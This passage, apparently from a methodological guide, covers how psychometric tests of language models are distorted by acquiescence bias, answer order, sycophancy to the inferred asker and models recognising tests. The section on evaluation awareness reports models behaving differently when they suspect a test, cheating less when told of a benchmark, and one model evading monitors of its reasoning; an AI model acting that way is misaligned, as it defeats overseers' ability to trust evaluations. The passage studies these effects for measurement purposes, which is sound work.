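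Some new tests still have this weakness. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with scenarios that offer two reasonable choices. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side of a value dimension, such as obedience against personal autonomy. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify by wording, the choice that raises the score came second. They never swapped the order in the main test, so a model that prefers second options would get a higher score. They acknowledge this and plan to rerun some models in both orders. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records don't show which models or how many scenarios it covered.

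Didenko and colleagues emphasise that the models kept roughly the same ranking across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fixed preference for the second option would also help keep the ranking stable.

### Two sets of items, two estimates

The remedy is to include items for which agreeing lowers the score. In a test of neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, "I keep my cool" is one of these reverse-keyed items, while "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing raises the score. An anxious person will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

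Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a measurement model:

response = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is the response bias, positive for a respondent who leans towards agreeing. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves two equations, one for the forward mean F and one for the reverse mean R:

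F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The bias has the same sign in both, while the trait changes sign. Subtracting the second equation from the first therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Half the difference between the forward and reverse means gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half their sum minus the midpoint gives the bias. Suppose a model has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 and its bias is 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0. Forward items alone would have given a score of 4.2, a strong trait, while reverse items alone would have given 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which would look like the opposite trait.

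A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait score of 3 and a bias score of 2. The 3 doesn't show that the model is moderate, and neither does a central score on the Political Compass.

The same reasoning works for yes-or-no questions, and it can change a study's conclusion. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five older models on 3,394 questions about English legal texts. One version of the questions offered two named answers, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions used the wording "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement.

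That conclusion depends on comparisons with the version that named both answers, where the answer equivalent to "yes" always came first. If the models favoured the first answer there, "no" would look unusually common everywhere else. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions avoids this problem. A consistent model without a bias would say "no" to exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time. By Braun's counts, GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time and the other four models between 35% and 40%. GPT-4o therefore had almost no bias on this measure, and the others leaned towards "yes", though some may have misread the word "disagree".

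### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied their model to the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits. Each trait has a nearly even mix of forward and reverse items. They compared existing answers from 20,993 people with answers from 56 language models, asking each model each item in a new conversation at temperature zero.

For each trait, the forward and reverse means were correlated across respondents. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means will have low reverse means. It will be positive if they differ mainly in response bias, because both means will be high for some respondents and low for others.

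| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Under this measurement model, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 84% for models (1.68/2) and 9% for people (0.18/2). Across the five traits, it was 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

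Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without these models, the correlations were lower but still between +0.55 and +0.74. Another possible explanation is that models misread negation, since many reverse items contain a word like "not". In tests by Hasan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 79% of questions correctly when the negation was part of a word, as in "Is it incorrect that...?", but only 18% when it was a separate word, as in "Is it not correct that...?" (The second form can sound like a request for agreement, so some of the wrong answers may be misunderstandings rather than mistakes in logic.) But when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse items without negation, no correlation changed by more than 0.08.

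Larger models were not much better. Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion weights, the correlation between size and the strength of the bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in either direction to be significant, so there may be a weak improvement with size.

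The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's for openness and extraversion. The 81% to 90% share describes a group made up mostly of open models, half of them with 7.5 billion weights or fewer, so it may not apply to differences between the leading models. Ten models are too few to calculate the share separately.

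### Making a profile by choosing the items

The researchers also tested 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of them questionnaires and others tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A task can be one-way too. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B whatever the options are will appear risk-seeking.

Across all 29 measures, the average correlation between items depended almost entirely on the share of reverse items (r = −0.95). On measures with few or no reverse items, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. People's answers became only somewhat less consistent as the share of reverse items rose (r = −0.41). So a model's high alpha on a questionnaire without reverse items is hardly evidence of a trait.

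A researcher can also produce a desired profile by selecting items. A model that tends to agree will look anxious on the forward items for neuroticism and calm on the reverse items. The gap between the two scores is twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues calculated both profiles for every model and found an average bias of 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The comparison understates human bias, because they calculated the human profile from averages over many people, in which opposite biases cancel out. This doesn't affect the difference between open and proprietary models.

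The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models lean towards disagreement, so post-training that teaches models to be agreeable doesn't fully explain it. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less stable across questionnaires and tasks, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it from every later test.

### How much the rest of the prompt contributes

Besides response bias, the instructions, the wording of an item and the symbols for the answers can all shift a model's responses. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared these effects with one that researchers want to measure, the effect of an assigned persona. They told 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, to answer two personality questionnaires as five different invented people. One was a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and coding late at night.

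The researchers wrote descriptions of five people, each in five versions, and used five instructions, five wordings of each item and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5, A–E and I–V. This made 3,125 prompts for every item. They measured how far the probabilities of the answers moved along the scale from one prompt to another. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the probabilities for two prompts that should have meant the same thing differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model.

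They then calculated how much of the variation each component explained, and used this to work out an artefact share. Suppose the choice of person explains 20% of the variation in the answers to an item, the instructions 12%, the symbols 9%, the item's wording 3% and the description's wording 1%. Together, the four artefacts explain 25%, so the artefact share is 25/(25 + 20) = 56%. In most models, the instructions and symbols had larger effects than rewording the item or the description. The choice of person mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion weights the artefact share exceeded 50% for some items. On the other questionnaire, which measures traits such as narcissism, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

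These shares depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The artefact share combines four components, while the person's share has only one, so the artefact share can exceed 50% even if the person matters more than any single artefact, as in the example above. The descriptions also give little information about some traits. Someone who enjoys yoga and photography could be talkative or quiet, so a model that answers "is talkative" in much the same way for all five people may be responding sensibly. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the weak descriptions could have inflated the artefact shares. They didn't test large or proprietary models, and they didn't reverse the order of the answers, which could have added another artefact.

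Their percentages aren't comparable with those of Meyer and colleagues, because one study explains why a model's answers change with the prompt and the other explains why different models answer the same prompt differently.

### What could still be real

A share of the variation between models says nothing about what the models have in common. Three invented models illustrate this with their scores for neuroticism:

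| Model | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

All three models have the same low neuroticism, one point below the midpoint, but their forward and reverse means rise together. The correlation is therefore +1, and response bias accounts for 100% of the variation between the models. Ranking them by their forward means would rank them by response bias.

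Real models may share tendencies in this way. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports low-to-moderate neuroticism in every system it tested. The scores changed very little when the researchers repeated the test, but a response bias could also produce stable scores. Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which is little evidence of a strong personality that all models share. A political lean is a better candidate for a shared tendency, since Debevc and colleagues found a libertarian-left lean in most models even after correcting for answer order and labels.

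Even a shared trait score may not reflect how models behave outside tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) reports that models shift their answers towards what society approves of. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, and neither rewording nor shuffling the questions removed the effect. Unlike acquiescence, this habit will be counted as a trait even with balanced keying, because a model that gives the approved answer will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool".

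Some differences between models also survive once researchers remove response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. They split each rating into five parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model + (model and word together) + noise

The "word" part is what the models agree on, and the "model" part is a model's general leaning towards high or low numbers. The part for model and word together is how differently a model rates a particular word from the other models, after allowing for that leaning. On average, agreement between the models accounted for 32.1% of the variation, and these differences accounted for 16.9%. The differences were smallest for pleasantness (4.8%) and largest for whether a word seems masculine or feminine (34.0%).

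The specific differences seem to be more than noise, because a model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 than from those of other models. Some of the 16.9% may still come from habits of using the scale, since the method removes only a constant leaning. For example, a model that avoids extreme numbers will rate pleasant words too low and unpleasant words too high, and the method counts this as a difference in how the model judges those words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences affect what models do in other situations.

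### Designing the form

A questionnaire should have as many reverse items as forward ones. The safest reverse items describe the opposite behaviour ("I keep my cool") instead of adding "not" to a forward item, because some models handle negation badly. Reversing the answer scale for the whole questionnaire isn't enough. When Meyer and colleagues tried it, consistency still depended on the share of reverse items. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which would be less work than writing new items, but nobody has tested this yet.

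If the options have no natural order, the tester should rotate them until each has appeared in every position, so a question with four options needs four versions. An average can hide the effect of option order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested how often a model chose "unknown" in questions about social bias. Using a single order changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and another answer when the options moved.

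Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, recommend reporting two numbers after rotation. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order, and the positional skew is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the positions. Consider two invented models that answer two-option questions in both orders. The first model flips on 40% of the questions and picks the first position in 60% of those. The second flips on only 10% but picks the first position in 90% of those. Both choose the first position 54% of the time overall:

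0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

The distinction matters because the two usual corrections address different problems. One estimates how much the model favours each letter and divides this out, which mainly reduces the skew. The other combines the probabilities from an order and its reverse, which mainly reduces flips. In tests of 41 models, combining the orders removed about a third of the flips, but some of the answers that became stable were wrong.

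Repeating a question unchanged provides a baseline for how often answers change anyway, as it does in hiring audits. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests LLM judges by both repeating the original scale and reversing it. If a judge gives the same score 92% of the time when the scale is repeated and 80% when it is reversed (invented figures), only the 12-point difference counts as sensitivity to the reversal.

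Each item should go into a fresh conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. Their scores varied little between separate conversations, but four of the five models' scores rose during a single conversation, even though the topics in between were neutral. Fresh conversations prevent this drift but don't remove response bias. Meyer and colleagues found that bias even when each item had its own conversation.

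A study should report the trait and the bias separately for each model, along with the forward and reverse means, because a model can score near the midpoint on the trait and still have a large bias.

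## Allowing for who the model thinks is asking

Balanced questions cancel a model's habit of agreeing with statements, but they can't cancel a habit of giving the answer the asker seems to want or a preference for socially approved answers.

### Interviewers and unnamed askers

Survey respondents answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, which researchers call an interviewer effect. In 1988, Anderson, Silver and Abramson examined how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. Language models have a similar tendency, called *sycophancy*, to shift their answers towards the user's views, identity or expectations. Post-training probably encourages this, since developers reward answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer agreement.

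A model can adjust its answers to the user even when the user hasn't stated an opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests 106 models on tag questions like the one in its title, where a single word hints at the answer the user hopes for. Even a neutral survey question suggests who is asking, because few people other than researchers send a chatbot multiple-choice questions about politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) had models describe the person most likely to be asking such questions. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as a clue.

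### Changing only the asker

In their main experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers from six models, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a long-running opinion survey.

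They first asked every question without saying who was asking. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, changing only an opening sentence that identified the asker. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead. In three more versions, the asker was a university researcher studying AI, a researcher at a progressive think tank, or a researcher at a conservative one.

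For the panel questions, they compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans, using the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a question has four ordered options, which Democrats choose 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time and Republicans 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. If a model picks the first option, Democrats' answers are on average 0.7 steps away and Republicans' are 1.7. Dividing by the three steps between the first and last options gives distances of 0.23 and 0.57, so the model's answer counts as closer to the Democrats'.

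When the models weren't told who was asking, all six leaned left on all three instruments. They scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on the Compass, on a scale from −2 to +2, and between −0.70 and −0.18 on the Typology, on a scale from −1 to +1. Their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of all panel questions. The table gives the range across models for the 500 most partisan questions.

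| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of "none" for each model |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive asker raised it by only 10 to 17. On the Compass, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre for the conservative asker. GPT-4o also moved right, but only from −1.12 to −0.50, so it stayed left of centre.

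Luck is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. The conservative asker had the larger effect in every model. If the direction were a coin toss for each model, they would all agree in only 2 of 64 cases. Three more rounds of answers gave the same result. The size of the asymmetry is much less certain. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one, based on average changes in distance of 0.081 and 0.010. But when they averaged four rounds, the leftward change in distance to the Democrats was zero, so no ratio could be calculated.

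To find out why the progressive asker made so little difference, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model name the answer the asker wanted before giving its own. With no stated asker, the models named the option most associated with Democrats 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. The models named the Democratic option 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit partly measures the model's accommodation to a researcher it predicts will want left-leaning answers.

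### How much of the lean is accommodation

The lean appears on all three instruments. Of the Compass's 62 propositions, Törnberg and Schimmel classed 36 as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. The scores here weight all propositions equally, unlike the website's own formula. A model that answered "agree" to everything would score 16/62, or +0.26, and one that disagreed with everything would score between −0.26 and −0.52, depending on how strongly it disagreed. Llama's −0.42 could therefore come from a habit of disagreeing, but the other five models scored −1.10 or lower, which that habit could not produce. The agreement between instruments supports the claim that these models answer more like Democrats when nobody states an identity. It can't show how much of this is accommodation, because all three instruments consist of multiple-choice questions and probably suggest the same kind of asker.

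The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that starts at 75% has only 25 points of room above it. Relative to the available room, the two effects are fairly similar. The progressive asker moved the models roughly 40% to 70% of the way to the top of the scale, and the conservative asker moved them roughly 40% to 80% of the way to the bottom. The distance measure is also limited, because no single answer can match a divided group. In the example above, even the best option is 0.23 away from the Democrats. A model with a real left-wing lean and ordinary sycophancy towards both sides would produce much the same asymmetry, so it doesn't show that models treat an unnamed asker as a progressive.

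Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling plays a part, but they also see a sign of accommodation, because models that leaned further left at baseline moved further right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80). With only six models, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant. The baseline is also part of both variables, since the shift is the baseline minus the score with the conservative asker. If those two scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between baseline and shift would still be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

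Comparing the starting position with the final one avoids the shared term. On the 30 most partisan questions, models that started closer to the Democrats tended to end further from them, but the correlation is only about 0.55. This result is consistent with the paper's conclusion but gives it very little support.

A more serious problem is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can sound like a request to answer in a conservative Republican's voice. Some of the shift would then come from the model following an instruction, which tells us little about how it treats Republicans who ask ordinary questions. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that left-leaning models should resist such an instruction, yet those models moved the most. But a model that plays a Republican will end up near the Republican position wherever it starts, so the models furthest to the left would move the most.

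Answers to a researcher who mentions working at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, are better evidence that the model accommodates the person asking. The researcher isn't asking the model to impersonate a conservative, and the answers also moved to the right, though by less. So the model probably does accommodate the asker to some extent, but the fall of 28 to 62 points probably overstates how much.

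The 75% figure also has two possible explanations. A model may choose an answer because it predicts that the asker wants it, or it may predict that a sensible asker wants the answer it already favours. When the models rated the unnamed asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle, so they can't have been assuming a strong progressive.

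If deference to an imagined researcher caused most of the lean, specifying an ordinary asker instead should reduce it considerably. Törnberg and Schimmel tested three such askers with the same 30 questions. The average distance from the Democrats rose by 0.035 for "an ordinary American" and 0.032 for a retiree, and fell by 0.008 for a student, compared with a rise of 0.469 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5's distance, however, rose from 0.172 to 0.315 for the ordinary American. Models might also give retirees left-leaning answers out of deference, which nobody checked. Still, the small average changes suggest that most of the lean doesn't depend on an imagined researcher.

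The study therefore gives good evidence that one score can't describe a model's answers to every user, but much weaker evidence that the left lean comes from the model's guess about the auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they haven't shown the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also infer the purpose of a test from a series of questions. Salecha's 2024 study of social desirability, the lean towards approved answers, is an early example. Salecha and Johannes Eichstaedt told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that they gave models personality questions one at a time, 20 at a time and all 100 at once. After about five questions, the answers began to shift towards more extraversion and less neuroticism. When the researchers announced a personality test, the shift was there from the start. The shift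 in GPT-4 would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Only reversing the questions reduced the shift, and not by much. Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents this build-up of clues, though a newer model may recognise the test from one question.

Models have since become better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use far better than chance. It also gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that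 recognition was declining. However, asking directly can suggest the answer, as the disguised hiring audits showed.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This result may partly reflect differences in style between the two kinds of prompt, and it doesn't show that the distinction affects the models' answers.

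In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often, sometimes without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, had found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

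A high rate of test recognition doesn't show how much recognition changes the results, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested this more directly. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative. The line also hints at what the testers care about, and because the models were told about the test, the result doesn't show how often they would recognise one on their own.

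Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour then became more common in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Recognition therefore explained part of the model's improvement. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how recognising tests changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

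### Measuring a response profile

Every prompt suggests some asker, so testers should try several plausible askers. The Swedish newspaper from the earlier example could request help with the same text while posing as an undecided voter, a supporter of each bloc and a teacher preparing a lesson, and also without an introduction. It should put the identity in a separate sentence, such as "I usually vote for the Social Democrats", because "As a Social Democrat" could be an instruction to write like one. It should also find out who the model thinks is asking, in a separate conversation so that the guess can't influence the answer.

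Prompts from real use help with both problems, because they contain the cues that users give and look less like a test. The newspaper should test these prompts with their mix of views intact, and also test neutral versions. Testers who have to invent a situation can make it more believable. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios for Petri, its automated auditing tool, and added a filter for unrealistic ones. Across ten models, both changes lowered how often the models recognised a test.

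Testers can score the effect of the asker with a method from *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts. *Poli-Bias* compared pairs of answers where only the user's nationality differed. A pair scores +1 if the answer shifts towards the user's country, −1 if it shifts away, and 0 if there is no difference or no clear direction. In an invented example, if 90 of 256 pairs shift towards the user's country, 30 shift away and 136 do neither, the average is 60/256, or 0.23. The three counts belong in the report as well, because opposite shifts cancel out in the average.

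The main result should be a profile with a separate figure for each asker. Suppose a model sides with Democrats on 90% of questions from progressives, 74% when users don't mention their politics, and 30% from conservatives. The overall figure depends on who uses the model:

| Users | Progressive | Not stated | Conservative | Overall share siding with Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First website | 20% | 70% | 10% | 73% |
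| Second website | 5% | 50% | 45% | 55% |

Both websites use the same model, but a published average would be wrong for at least one of them. Each website can calculate its own figure from the full profile. Testers can also add a row for a prompt that announces a test. If the figure in that row differs from the figure for the same prompt without the announcement, the model's answers depend on whether it has been told it is being tested, and its other scores may not hold in ordinary use.

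## Checking scores against behaviour

Even after balancing the questions and varying the asker, a researcher has only questionnaire answers. Psychologists evaluate a new test in three ways, each harder than the last. They repeat it to see whether the scores stay the same, compare it with other tests of the same trait, and check whether it predicts what people do in other situations.

A questionnaire can give consistent results and agree with other questionnaires but still fail to predict behaviour. For example, a model might strongly agree with "I keep my answers short" but write 800 words whenever a user asks it anything. It might strongly agree again tomorrow, and also agree with "I get to the point quickly" on another questionnaire. Both questionnaires measure how the model describes itself, so finding the problem requires counting the words in its answers.

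### A questionnaire written for language models

Several earlier studies found that models' scores on human personality tests don't match their behaviour, possibly because traits like extraversion don't fit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 new items about things models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The items were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras gave every item to each of 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, starting a new conversation each time.

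Factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the statements into five scales:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests or treating them with caution)
- boldness (being original and opinionated)
- verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help)

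The scales were highly repeatable. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the last 15, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every scale.

In the second check, a model's positions on the statements had almost no relation to its positions in the scenarios, even though both covered the same topics (the average correlation was −0.07).

For the third check, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, four for each scale, and collected five answers to each request, or 2,500 in total. Three LLM judges rated the answers on the five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, with a median of 37 human ratings per model. The table gives the correlations across the models.

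| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models differ, but the models' descriptions of themselves were only weakly related to either group's assessments. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

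Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models. The scale also doesn't seem to measure length, since it correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in an answer. It correlated more strongly with offers of further help (0.35).

The result for guardedness is uncertain because people's ratings were averaged over all 20 requests, and only four of those were chosen to give a model a reason to be cautious. A guarded model has little to refuse when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation. On the four chosen requests, the correlation was +0.35, compared with −0.14 across all 20. Contreras treats this only as a hypothesis, because each model had just six to nine ratings on those requests and the result isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all five scales,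 the average correlation on the targeted requests was only 0.01.

An earlier version of the paper also reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but that came from a scoring mistake. Contreras forgot to reverse the scores on items where agreement counts against the trait. The wrongly scored scale correlated −0.42 with the correct one, so the mistake roughly reversed the scale.

### Allowing for noisy ratings

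Noise in the ratings lowers any correlation with them, so a low correlation could be due to the raters. Contreras checked this by randomly splitting each model's human ratings into two halves and correlating the halves' averages across models. After adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each half, Contreras found that the ratings' reliability ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness.

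A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is the highest correlation we could expect to observe, even if the two traits were perfectly related. For verbosity it is √(0.994 × 0.31) = 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.56 = 0.71 after correction. For guardedness it is √(0.975 × 0.62) = 0.78, so −0.14 becomes −0.14/0.78 = −0.18. Noisy ratings therefore can't explain the weak correlation for guardedness. The corrected correlations for the other three scales are also small, between −0.18 and 0.26.

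The corrected correlation of 0.71 for verbosity doesn't establish a strong relationship. Dividing the ends of the uncorrected correlation's interval by the same 0.56 gives a range from −0.32 to 1.25, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The correction removes the expected effect of noise, but it doesn't make the estimate more certain.

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Checked against LLM judges alone, this scale would have seemed fairly valid. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the difference, since correcting for it raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain it either. Contreras suggests that the models and the judges learned similar ideas in training about what a helpful assistant sounds like.

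This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) on one of five scales, with no correction for multiple tests. The possibility is still a good reason not to use one language model's ratings as the only check on another's description of itself.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three checks to established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. It tested 17 models, mostly open ones that are now old.

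When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as people, but some changed most of their answers when the order of the answer options was reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism questionnaire.

The second check compared questionnaires on different topics whose scores are related in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and two other expected relationships also appeared (0.43 and −0.37). Jung and colleagues count this as a pass. But with 17 models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and none of the three reaches it, so the pass is tentative.

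For the third check, each questionnaire had a matching task:

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Use of stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Difference in the neighbourhoods' prosperity |
| Morality | Advise on dilemmas | Share of advice that upholds a value, such as fairness |

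None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. For the five moral values, they were negative or weakly positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The indirect tests of stereotypes described earlier rely on the same difference.

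The negative correlations may have other causes, though. The list of "communal" words in the test of reference letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" so counts as more communal than one that praises "his work", and part of the sexism score probably just reflects grammar. All 16 models in this comparison also had similar scores, between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 means no difference between men and women, so small errors could easily have changed their order.

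The housing task is a better measure, but it also depends on knowledge. A model without information about Chicago's neighbourhoods can't steer Black users towards the poorer ones. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no gap (0.01), while the gap for Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.86 in the 7B version to 3.21 in the 72B version. Larger models are probably also better at giving acceptable answers to a racism questionnaire. Model size could then produce the negative correlation without any direct link between the score and the behaviour. A company that chose a model by its questionnaire score would still be misled.

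Measures of behaviour need checking too. Contreras used a word list to count signs of refusal, but dropped the measure after finding that models with higher counts seemed *less* guarded to people (−0.42), apparently because the list picked up polite deflections.

### Evidence in favour of self-report

The best-known evidence that personality scores can be valid comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; peer-reviewed version 2025). They gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity. Each model answered under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. A typical biography mentioned a favourite food or a job in an animal shelter.

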